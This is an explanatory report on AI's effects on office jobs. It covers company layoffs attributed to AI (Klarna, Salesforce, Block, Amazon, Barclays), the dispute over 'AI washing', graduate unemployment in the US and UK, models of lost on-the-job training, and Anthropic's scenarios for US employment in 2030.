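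Developers work on material that is already digital, so an agent can read a program's entire code and every past change to it. In a law firm or a bank, much of the relevant knowledge is in phone calls, in confidential files that departments keep separate, or in the memory of the person who has handled the client for ten years. An employer has to make that information available before an agent can do comparable work.

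Developers were also early and willing users of AI. They build AI tools, can fix a faulty setup themselves and usually need no license to practice. Demirer and colleagues call software by far the most advanced use of generative AI and warn that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. This suggests that AI will spread more slowly in law and finance, where someone has to sign the audit or answer to the court.

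Payroll and invoice clerks could lose more work to AI than software developers have, even if the clerks' employers start using agents years later. Their work shares some of the features that help AI in software, since the inputs are mostly digital and the totals can be checked. A company with the same number of employees also needs the same number of payslips, even if they become cheaper to produce.

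## Companies that cut staff and named AI

As with payroll, people don't want more customer service when it becomes cheaper, so a company whose AI answers customers' questions needs fewer agents. Companies have been trying AI in support centers for longer than in most other office work. They now also cite AI when they lay off other office workers, but they publish much less evidence that it does the work of the people they lay off.

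### A tool for 5,000 support agents

The best early evidence concerns a tool that helped support agents rather than replacing them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The tool, built on an early OpenAI model, suggested replies during each conversation, which the agent could use, change or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it.

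Agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30% for the less skilled and less experienced, while the best and most experienced agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The researchers attribute this to the tool learning from the best agents' conversations and passing their habits on to beginners.

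If each agent resolves 15% more issues per hour, a company needs about 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of chats. However, the study did not measure layoffs, and new agents with the tool were less likely to quit. Beginners gained the most in this study but were the group that fell behind in the Stanford payroll data. One possible reason is that later systems answer customers directly instead of helping beginners do so.

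### Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in the assistant's first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and had their problems solved in under two minutes instead of 11. The assistant uses OpenAI's models, and the announcement was good publicity for both companies.

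In May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for flexible remote support work so that customers could always reach a person. The reversal, as many commentators called it, was small. By November 2025 Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before.

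Outside contractors employ most of Klarna's support agents, including those whose chats the assistant took over, so Klarna's own headcount doesn't include them. The company had about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 and 3,400 two years later, mainly because it stopped replacing people who left. Siemiatkowski put normal departures at 15–20% a year. At 20%, a complete hiring freeze would have reduced the staff to about 3,500 in two years. AI may have made the freeze possible, but headcount would have fallen about as much if Klarna had frozen hiring only to save money before its share sale.

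Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said on a podcast in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed "less heads". AI agents were handling about half of customer conversations, which is roughly consistent with the 44% fall in staff. One would expect a somewhat smaller cut, because AI tends to get the easy questions and the rest take longer. But not all of the 4,000 lost their jobs. Salesforce said that it had stopped filling vacant support posts and had moved hundreds of people to sales and other departments. Salesforce also sells the AI software that Benioff was describing.

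In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed that claim before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank apologized, conceded that the jobs were not redundant and let the employees stay.

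The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week should have raised doubts that it could do without 45 people. If an agent takes 40 calls a day, or 200 in a five-day week, the drop would save the work of about ten people.

These companies are not typical. The research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in late 2025, and only 20% said they had cut human agents because of AI.

### Block

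In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its head, Jack Dorsey, wrote to employees that the business was strong and that AI tools, combined with smaller teams, had changed how a company can work. Gross profit had grown 17% in 2025, to about $10.4 billion. After the announcement, Block's shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading.

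Block had also grown quickly, from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 four years later. Dorsey admitted on X that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic because he had built separate organizations for Square and Cash App, but said he had corrected this in 2024. When Block cut 931 jobs in March 2025, he told staff that the aim was not to replace people with AI. Less than a year later, Block gave AI as the main reason for a cut four times as large.

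Coding agents had improved a great deal in between, so the change of reason isn't necessarily a pretext. Block's finance chief said its engineers were putting over 40% more code into use than in September 2025. But even if every employee had become 40% more productive, Block could have done the same work with only about 29% fewer people. It cut about 40%, including many who don't write code. Evidence from other software companies also shows that much of the extra code never becomes finished products. Block was therefore relying at least partly on gains it had yet to make, or on giving up some of the work.

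Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Nine months later, few had made cuts on that scale.

### Amazon

Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, together nearly 9% of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees. Its explanations varied. In June 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy had told staff that AI would reduce the corporate workforce over the next few years. In the October announcement, human resources chief Beth Galetti called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said that Amazon needed fewer layers of management to move quickly. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cut was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed layers that had built up as the company grew. When it announced the January cut, Amazon again emphasized layers and bureaucracy.

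Amazon made a net profit of about $78 billion in 2025. It has not published figures showing that AI took over the work of those 30,000 people. The closest it has come is Jassy's claim in 2024 that its coding assistant had saved 4,500 developer-years in updating old Java programs. That was a single project, and Amazon might never have assigned so many people to it.

AI may have mattered more to Amazon's layoffs as an expense than as a replacement for workers. Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026, largely on data centers and chips. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save about $6 billion a year, or 3% of that budget. That is still a useful sum, because Amazon had only $11.2 billion of free cash flow left after investment in 2025. AI spending could have contributed to the layoffs even if AI did none of the work, although Amazon did not give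 this as its reason.

### Barclays and Procter & Gamble in autumn 2026

Procter & Gamble announced the largest of the autumn cuts discussed here. It plans to eliminate 20–30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, including contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) reports that the division employs about 52,000 people in 35 countries, so the plan would eliminate 10,400 to 15,600 jobs. Most of these jobs are in manufacturing and logistics, so the case has little bearing on office work.

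In October, the British bank Barclays said its 2026 restructuring would eliminate about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce, including 1,000 that had already gone. Around 60% of the measures concern support functions, "including fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive", finance director Anna Cross said (Mawson, 2026, *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs*). The bank's pre-tax profit had risen 12% to £2.3 billion, though analysts had expected more, and it announced a £500 million share buyback (Ingham, 2026, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI*). It wanted to lower its costs permanently to free money for investment, according to *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (The News International, 2026).

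Barclays said that better technology for customers had reduced call center volumes by 10% in a year, and that the number of employees per branch had also fallen by about 10%. It did not say how much of this was due to AI rather than, for example, a better banking app. Mawson reports no comparable figure for developers.

The expected savings also suggest that AI is only part of the program. Barclays expects to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, or £220,000 for each of the 5,000 jobs. A typical support employee costs far less than that, so much of the saving probably comes from other changes, such as retiring old computer systems.

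### How a layoff gets the AI label

The figures most often quoted on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. If a company names AI, its cuts can count as AI cuts, even though nobody checks whether AI now does the work.

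In November 2026 AI was a stated reason for 20,992 of 75,321 announced cuts, or 28%, according to the trade publication Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The figures for the year vary greatly from month to month:

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
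| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August to October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The rows for July and for August to October come from subtracting one cumulative total from the next. *AI Drives Highest Job Cuts in Technology Sector Since August 2024* (2026) reports that employers attributed more job cuts to AI in May than in any other month on record.

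A few large announcements, rather than changes in AI's usefulness, drive the monthly count of AI cuts, and Procter & Gamble's was probably the main one in November. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Procter & Gamble's factory and logistics plan for 2030 would cut up to 15,600 jobs. If Challenger used that number and classed all of it as AI, the plan made up about three-quarters of the AI cuts of November 2026.

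CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution with these figures, partly because they don't separate near-term cuts from later ones. Some announced cuts never happen.

The count can also be too low because it misses cuts made by leaving posts vacant, as Klarna did. If an employer describes AI-related cuts in other words, they may also be counted in a different category. In the first nine months of 2025, Challenger recorded 17,375 cuts under AI and 20,219 under "technological update", some of which probably involved AI.

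Even if AI caused all the job cuts that companies attribute to it, they are a small share of US layoffs. US employers laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2026 cuts attributed to AI average about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of that figure.

### The dispute over AI washing

AI washing means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. It lets executives sound forward-looking instead of admitting to weak sales or hiring too many people, which would make them sound incompetent. Block's share price suggests that investors reward companies for attributing layoffs to AI, although they could have been responding to the lower costs alone. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives the more extreme example of Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI.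 That rise shows the market's enthusiasm for AI, but it was not a reward for layoffs.

Layoff filings are better evidence of AI's role in job cuts than statements to investors, because a company has more reason to be careful about what it tells the government. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that give notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if automation or AI contributed. About 160 companies, including Amazon, gave notice in the first year or so, and none ticked the box. Labor market data also show no replacement of workers "en masse", as Elena Magrini, an economist at the analytics firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

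The official filings understate the effect of AI if many employers avoid naming it. Ticking the box on the form invites questions from unions, journalists and politicians, so companies may leave it empty even when AI played a part. The public is also hostile to AI layoffs, which gives companies that sell to consumers good reason to cite bureaucracy instead. Amazon's explanations shifted toward bureaucracy.

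Some companies can point to work that AI took over, which is another argument against widespread AI washing. Klarna and Salesforce reported how many conversations their systems handled, and neither figure would make sense if AI were only an excuse. Companies outside technology, which have less to gain from looking advanced, have also attributed cuts to AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record, and Human Resources Director reports that Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions. This evidence is weaker, since an insurer could also cite AI because it is fashionable.

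The yearly totals are consistent with companies relabeling ordinary layoffs as AI cuts, but they don't prove it. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160% from the first eleven months of 2025 to the same period of 2026, while all other cuts fell by half, from about 1,116,000 to 550,000. Nearly half of that fall came from the government sector, which had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025, and relabeling by private companies can't explain that part.

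### Cuts made in advance

Many executives say they cut staff because they expect AI to do the work later. The argument about AI washing tends to leave out this case, because it assumes that a company either replaced people with AI or lied about it. Davenport and Srinivasan report a survey of 1,006 executives worldwide in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance* (Harvard Business Review, January 2026). In anticipation of AI, 39% had made small or moderate cuts, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people than usual. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI that was already in use.

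Surveys of more representative groups of firms find much less change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to lower employment by 0.7% on average over the next three years. In the US, 0.7% of total employment is about 1.1 million jobs. In a 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York of firms in its region, at most about 1% of service firms had laid off anyone because of AI in the previous six months, but 13% expected to do so in the next six.

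Question wording probably explains part of the gap. An executive asked about cuts "in anticipation of AI" may include a hiring freeze that would have happened anyway. Davenport and Srinivasan's respondents may also come from larger companies that are more interested in AI, while a representative sample includes many small firms with nothing to cut. Across the surveys, however, executives expect more job losses than they have seen so far.

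When a company lays off staff because it expects AI to do their work, AI is one cause of the job losses, but the layoffs are weak evidence of what AI can do. If the system performs worse than expected, the company has to rehire, as Commonwealth Bank effectively did, or let its service get worse.

### Finding out whether AI caused a layoff

A company's claim that AI replaced employees is more credible if AI was already doing their work before they left, and enough of it to match the number of jobs cut. A company that has figures on this can easily publish them, as Salesforce did. Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls a week do not account for the jobs it cut, and Block's coding gains account for only part of its cut.

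A company's recent hiring and finances show whether it had reasons besides AI to cut staff. A company with good profits isn't in an emergency but may still be overstaffed, as Block was. Events after the cuts are often more informative than the announcement. Overtime, new contractors or similar vacancies in a country with lower wages suggest that people are still doing the work.

| Company | Jobs | Work that AI reportedly took over | Other likely causes |
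|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | About 2,100 of its own, 2022–2024 | Two-thirds of chats, mostly from contractors' staff | Saving money before a share sale |
| Salesforce | About 4,000 support posts | About half of support conversations | Transfers to other departments |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45, withdrawn | 2,000 calls a week, disputed by the union | None established |
| Block | Over 4,000 | 40% more code per engineer | Overhiring |
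| Amazon | About 30,000 | No figure published | Management layers, AI spending |
| Barclays | About 5,000 | Part of a 10% fall in calls | General cost cutting |

The evidence for replacement is strongest at Salesforce and in Klarna's customer service, where a system answers questions that people used to answer and the company can count them. It is weakest at Amazon, which made by far the largest cut. The work of managers and planners can't be counted this way, so even an honest company might be unable to say how much of it AI has taken over.

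An outsider would also need a comparison with similar companies or departments that had not adopted AI, like the one Chen and Stratton made for coding agents. Layoff announcements never include such a comparison.

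## Graduates looking for a first office job

When companies hire fewer people, many of those affected are new graduates. Irene Chang, who graduated in engineering from Georgia Tech in May 2026, had sent about 450 applications and attended 19 interviews by August without an offer, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Recent US graduates have had more trouble finding work than those who graduated just before the pandemic, but much of this is due to causes other than AI. If AI does the routine work that beginners used to learn from, companies may later have too few experienced people.

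### Unemployed and underemployed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 who have at least a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). It was about 5.7% at the end of 2025. The rate for all US workers was 4.2% in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026* (2026), and 4.03% in November, according to Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026).

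Of recent graduates with jobs, 42.5% were underemployed, meaning that they worked in occupations that typically don't require a degree. In *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don’t need*, Lichtenberg (2026) connects this figure with youth protests from Kathmandu to Paris and with "elite overproduction", the idea that a society becomes unstable when it educates more people for high positions than it can offer.

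The figure is weak evidence for that idea, and for an effect of AI. Underemployment has risen only slightly in three years, according to *Class of 2026* (2026), an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The New York Fed also cautions that underemployed graduates aren't necessarily in badly paid or unskilled jobs, and some move on to other work after gaining experience.

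### How much of the rise came before AI

Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than other workers. The table compares their unemployment rate with the official rate for all workers. The graduates' figure for early 2023 comes from SIEPR, which reports that their rate rose by 1.6 percentage points over the next three years.

| Period | Recent graduates | All workers | Difference, in points |
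|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 3.6% | 3.8% | −0.2 |
| Early 2023 | 4.0% | 3.5% | +0.5 |
| Early 2026 | 5.6% | 4.2% | +1.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5.2% | 4.2% | +1.0 |

Graduates' position worsened by 1.6 points relative to all workers between March 2019 and early 2026. About 0.7 points of the decline came before early 2023, when few companies used language models. AI could therefore have caused at most a little over half of it, and that much only if nothing else hurt graduates after early 2023.

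*New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) dates the reversal to early 2019, before ChatGPT and the pandemic. That is slightly earlier than the table suggests, probably because Olson uses yearly averages and a different rate for all workers.

In the 1990s, young graduates found jobs much faster than people of the same age who had only finished high school. That advantage has almost disappeared. In the Cleveland Fed's *Young college graduates are losing one of their biggest advantages* (2025), Cline and Kaymak consider this the main reason for graduates' high unemployment, and they conclude from the timing that AI is not the main cause. But a thirty-year decline can't easily explain why graduates' unemployment rate rose 1.6 points in three years.

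A general slowdown in hiring can raise graduate unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. EPI names the low hiring rate as a major cause of graduates' difficulties. Unemployment settles where as many people find jobs each month as lose or leave them, at a rate of s / (s + f), where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. In an invented example where s is 1% and f is 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If f falls to 18% and s stays the same, unemployment rises to 5.3%, an increase close to the one graduates experienced. Companies may hire less because of AI, high costs or an uncertain economy, and the formula can't distinguish between these causes.

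The New York Fed's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) attributes 64% of the increase in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. CBS News reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. If the estimate refers to that rise, remote work explains about 0.4 percentage points, far less than the two-point rise among 22- to 27-year-olds between March 2019 and March 2026. The 2022–2025 average is also a poor measure of the effect of the coding and office agents that companies adopted later.

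Fairlie and Wu looked for an effect of those newer systems on graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, after Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that unemployment among that year's graduates could be the highest in years. They used survey data on 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree. They compared June, July and August with the same months of earlier years, because graduates' unemployment is normally almost two percentage points higher in summer. They also counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, which added nearly two more points. Even by this wider measure, graduates' unemployment didn't rise significantly, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in 2026 where remote work was more common.

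That result makes a sudden collapse in 2026 unlikely. It doesn't contradict the 19% gap in the Stanford payroll study, since graduates who take jobs less exposed to AI don't count as unemployed.

### Fewer advertisements in Britain

In August 2026, British newspapers reported the worst graduate job market on record. The job site Adzuna had listed 8,383 graduate vacancies in July, down almost half from 15,397 a year earlier. Ball (2026) estimates in *Is this really the worst graduate labour market 'on record'?* that even the larger number was 5–10% of the jobs graduates obtained that year. If the total number of graduate jobs had halved, the market would be worse than in the recession of 1981 or the lockdown of 2020, and no other data show that.

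Adzuna's category also leaves out many of the jobs graduates do. Wonkhe's *Are graduates facing the worst jobs market on record?* points out that the figure is a daily average of advertisements that ask for a degree or are aimed at graduates. In the same month, Adzuna advertised 187,672 teaching posts.

Surveys of employers show a much smaller decline. The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), which represents organizations that recruit students, found in its 2025 survey that graduate vacancies had fallen by 8%. Its 2026 survey found that graduate jobs had stabilized, though with a record 141 applications for each (ISE, 2026). The number was 86 in 2023, according to *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026).

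The rise in applications exaggerates the shortage of jobs, because AI makes applying easier. If 100 graduates each apply for 20 of 50 jobs, each job receives 40 applications on average. If AI lets each graduate send 40, the average rises to 80 for the same 50 jobs. ISE (2026) suggests that some employers now advertise less often or search for candidates on LinkedIn instead, so AI may have reduced the number of advertisements without reducing the number of jobs.

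British graduates still face strong competition for jobs. Brooks cites an ISE finding that 62% more graduates applied for jobs meant for school-leavers. HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years* reports that the Civil Service Fast Stream, a highly selective training program for future senior officials, received 72,691 applications in 2025 and recommended 754 people, about 1%. Earlier graduates who are still looking for work add to the competition.

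As in the US, AI is at most one cause of lower graduate hiring. IBTimes UK's *Graduate Job Vacancies Plunge to 8,383, Reaching a Ten-Year Low* (2026) gives cost control as the main reason. Ball, who works for the education technology organization Jisc, looked for evidence that AI was widely replacing graduates and found none convincing (*The graduate jobs market isn’t collapsing*, 2026). Jisc and the ISE both work closely with recruiters, who may prefer not to say they are replacing young people with software.

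### How beginners pay for their training

A trainee lawyer who reviews contracts does work the firm can sell and learns to recognize a bad clause. The work and the training are hard to separate, so automating the review can also take away a trainee's chance to learn.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model on-the-job training as an exchange. Beginners want an expert's knowledge but can't afford to buy it, so in return they do routine work for less pay than the work is worth. The expert passes on the knowledge gradually, because a trainee who learned everything at once could leave.

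Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $100,000 a year, and its partners spend $40,000 worth of time teaching the trainee. If the trainee's work brings in $140,000, the firm breaks even. If AI reduces the value of that work to $70,000, the firm loses $70,000 a year, or $210,000 over a three-year traineeship. It could recover the money by later paying the lawyer less than the going rate, but a competitor that has spent nothing on training could then offer more. The firm would break even if the trainee accepted a salary of $30,000, but few people can live on that while repaying student loans.

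In the model, AI can also help preserve apprenticeships. If it makes fully trained lawyers more productive, training becomes more valuable, and beginners will accept worse terms to get it. Apprenticeships survive if this gain is large enough to make up for the lost value of routine work. They are therefore most at risk in professions where AI does the simple tasks but adds little to an expert's output.

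Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, follows the consequences across generations:

1. Beginners learn skills that are hard to write down by working beside experienced people on simple tasks.
2. AI takes over some of those tasks. Experienced people can produce more with fewer beginners, so output rises at once.
3. Fewer beginners learn the skills, and the next generation of experts is less capable.
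4. Those experts have less to teach, so the loss grows over time.

An employer has little reason to preserve entry-level work for the training it provides, because much of the benefit goes to later employers and to people who haven't started work yet. Ide roughly calculates that automating this work could lower long-term US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. After 30 years, the economy would be about 1.5% to 10% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The range is wide because little is known about how much of the work will be automated.

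Both models assume that people learn mainly by doing the tasks AI takes over, which may be wrong in some professions. A firm could give trainees old cases to practice on, as airlines use simulators, though it would have to pay for hours that bring in no revenue. People can also learn from AI. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's 2025 study of support agents, those who had used the AI tool remained more productive during outages, which suggests that they had learned from it. Ide accepts that AI assistants can replace some of the lost training, but warns that people have less reason to learn a skill when a machine always supplies the answer.

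It will take years to find out who is right, because if companies stop hiring beginners, the shortage of workers with ten years' experience appears only a decade later. Internships may give an earlier indication. Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026) reports that applications for university-level internships in the UK rose by 27% while employers reduced the number of places.

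### Employers that hire more beginners

Some employers have decided that they still need juniors. IBM said in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the US that year. It said it had rewritten the jobs so that beginners spend less time on routine coding and more time with customers. IBM sells AI software and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the view that companies can use AI and still add staff.

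Isherwood (2026) reports that 30% of British employers in the ISE's previous survey had increased student hiring. The same survey projected a 7% fall in student vacancies for 2026, so cuts by other employers more than offset these increases.

In City AM's *Graduate jobs crisis* (2026), a graduate recruiter argues that graduates are worth hiring because they use AI more readily than people with ten years' experience. The recruiter's firm accepts fewer than 1% of the people whose résumés it reviews, so this advantage may not extend to the average graduate.

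More employers plan to change entry-level work than to abolish it. In an ISE survey, 87% of employers expected AI to reshape graduate and apprentice jobs, including 29% who expected significant changes. This fits Garicano and Rayo's model, in which employers have to find beginners other work worth paying for if their routine work no longer covers the cost of training them.

### What a bad start costs

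No one can yet measure how AI will affect the lifetime earnings of people who graduated in 2025, but studies of people who graduated into recessions offer an analogy.

Kahn (2010) followed white American men who left college between 1979 and 1989. For each additional percentage point of national unemployment at graduation, they earned 6–7% less at first and about 2.5% less after 15 years. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found smaller losses per point among male Canadian graduates. A typical recession, which raised unemployment by five points, lowered their earnings by about 9% at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten, adding up to nearly half a year's pay.

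The loss these results imply for today's graduates depends on which unemployment rate one uses. The rate for recent US graduates rose by two points between March 2019 and March 2026, which would mean an initial loss of about 3.6% on the Canadian estimate and 12–14% on Kahn's. But both studies used unemployment in the wider economy, which had risen by only about 0.4 points. That would mean an initial loss of less than 3% even on Kahn's estimate. Larry Katz, a labor economist at Harvard, says it feels like a recession for young graduates although the economy isn't in one, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*. If he is right, the higher figures are more relevant.

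The analogy could also be too optimistic. The Canadian graduates recovered mainly by moving to better-paying employers once the economy improved. If AI permanently reduces the number of junior posts, there may be fewer such employers to move to. Someone who has spent three years outside the profession would then compete with new graduates for the remaining posts.

A bad start to a career can also affect health much later. Schwandt and von Wachter (2020) found that Americans who entered the labor market during the recession of the early 1980s had higher death rates from their late thirties onward, with more deaths from heart disease, lung cancer, liver disease and drug overdoses. That recession was much deeper than anything graduates have faced in 2026.

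### Losing a job in mid-career

Experienced office workers have kept their jobs so far, but they have more to lose than graduates if they are laid off. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs when their employers shrank in the 1980s. Several years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have. Much of a long-serving worker's pay can depend on knowledge of one company or industry, which a new employer doesn't need.

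Davis and von Wachter (2011) added up such losses over 20 years for men who had been with their employer for at least three years before a mass layoff. Discounted to the time of the layoff, the loss was worth 1.4 years of previous earnings when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. For someone who earned $80,000 a year, that is $112,000 or $224,000. The lower figure is the better guide at the unemployment rate of late 2026. A wave of AI layoffs large enough to push unemployment above 8% would roughly double each person's loss and affect more people.

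Losing a job can severely harm health. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after the loss. A man who lost his job at 40 could expect to live 1 to 1.5 years less.

Many of these men worked in manufacturing in regions where whole industries were shrinking. A dismissed accountant in a large city probably has more alternatives, unless AI is reducing demand for the same skills everywhere. These studies also cover people who lost their jobs, so they don't apply to an accountant who stays employed while AI takes over the routine work.

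### Changed plans

Students have begun to respond to AI, though few have changed their career plans because of it. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* reports that 13% of British students in a survey by Jisc and the ISE said they had done so, up from 10% a year earlier. The survey had only 710 early-career respondents, so the increase could be due to chance. In the US, most university computing departments surveyed by the Computing Research Association in autumn 2025 reported falling undergraduate enrollment. Students may have been reacting to AI or to the weak job market for young developers.

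Leaving computing is risky because a student who chose a degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, when the market may have changed again and fewer computing graduates will be competing for jobs. One in four graduates would skip university altogether if they could choose again, according to The Global Recruiter's *1 in 4 Graduates Would Skip University if Choosing Again* (2026).

Women may need to change their plans more than men. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that 9.6% of women's jobs in high-income countries were in its highest category of exposure to AI, compared with 3.5% of men's. Much of the difference comes from clerical work, which many women enter without a degree, so focusing on graduates can leave out part of the problem.

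Research has found little measurable effect of AI on workers' wellbeing. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) used a German household survey from 2000 to 2020 and found no decline in life satisfaction or mental health among workers in exposed occupations. Workers who reported using AI were slightly less satisfied with life and work. The data end before ChatGPT's release and cover people with jobs, so they can't show how a long search for a first job affects graduates. In a Jisc survey of 5,000 recent British graduates, 20% had applied for more than 100 jobs.

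### What the public expects

In the same survey, 44% of graduates felt that AI was threatening their career prospects and reducing the number of jobs, according to Times Higher Education's *Drop in graduate employment ‘a cooling, not a collapse’*. This figure combines a personal worry with a belief about the whole labor market, and a graduate could hold one without the other.

US polls were more pessimistic even before agents became common in offices. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of adults were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently". A year earlier, 64% of the public and 39% of AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The Reuters figure is higher partly because people can worry about job losses without expecting them. In a Harvard poll of 18- to 29-year-olds from late 2025, 59% saw AI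 as a threat to their job prospects.

Attitudes to AI in general vary more between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In many of these countries, young people were less concerned than older people. But the question didn't mention jobs, and a student who enjoys using a chatbot may still fear that employers will use one instead of hiring.

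## Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 and rival forecasts

Korinek and colleagues built an economic model to estimate how many US jobs a given advance in AI would eliminate by 2030. In their paper, which Anthropic published in September 2026, they describe a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario but don't say how likely each one is. Unemployment stays below 5% in the first two scenarios and reaches the 10–20% that Amodei warned of in 2025 only in the extreme one.

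Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. The paper is consistent with his view, because all three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

### Six assumptions about AI

The scenarios differ mainly in six inputs:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
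|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The same money buys about 35% more of the task with a gain of 0.30, 57% more with a gain of 0.45, and more than twice as much with a gain of 0.80.

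The last input is how well an unemployed office worker can compete for a job outside the cognitive occupations. In normal times, an hour of this worker's search is 0.17 times as effective as an hour of search by someone already in those other occupations. Korinek and colleagues derived this number from survey data in which about one in seven people who found a job moved between the two groups. They lowered it in the harsher scenarios because many office workers would be searching at once for jobs that other employers had not yet created.

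Only the starting values of the first two inputs come from measurements of AI, and the values for 2030 are assumptions. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks AI can do at 14%, which is Anthropic's observed exposure averaged over all occupations, and they put use at 10%. A Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but only for a few of their tasks.

### From tasks to output

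Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of the economy's work that people or machines do with AI. In mid-2026 that share was 1.4% (0.14 × 0.10). By 2030 it is 4% in the modest scenario (0.2 × 0.2), 12% in the substantial one (0.3 × 0.4) and 30% in the extreme one (0.5 × 0.6). The extreme scenario requires a 21-fold increase in the share in three and a half years.

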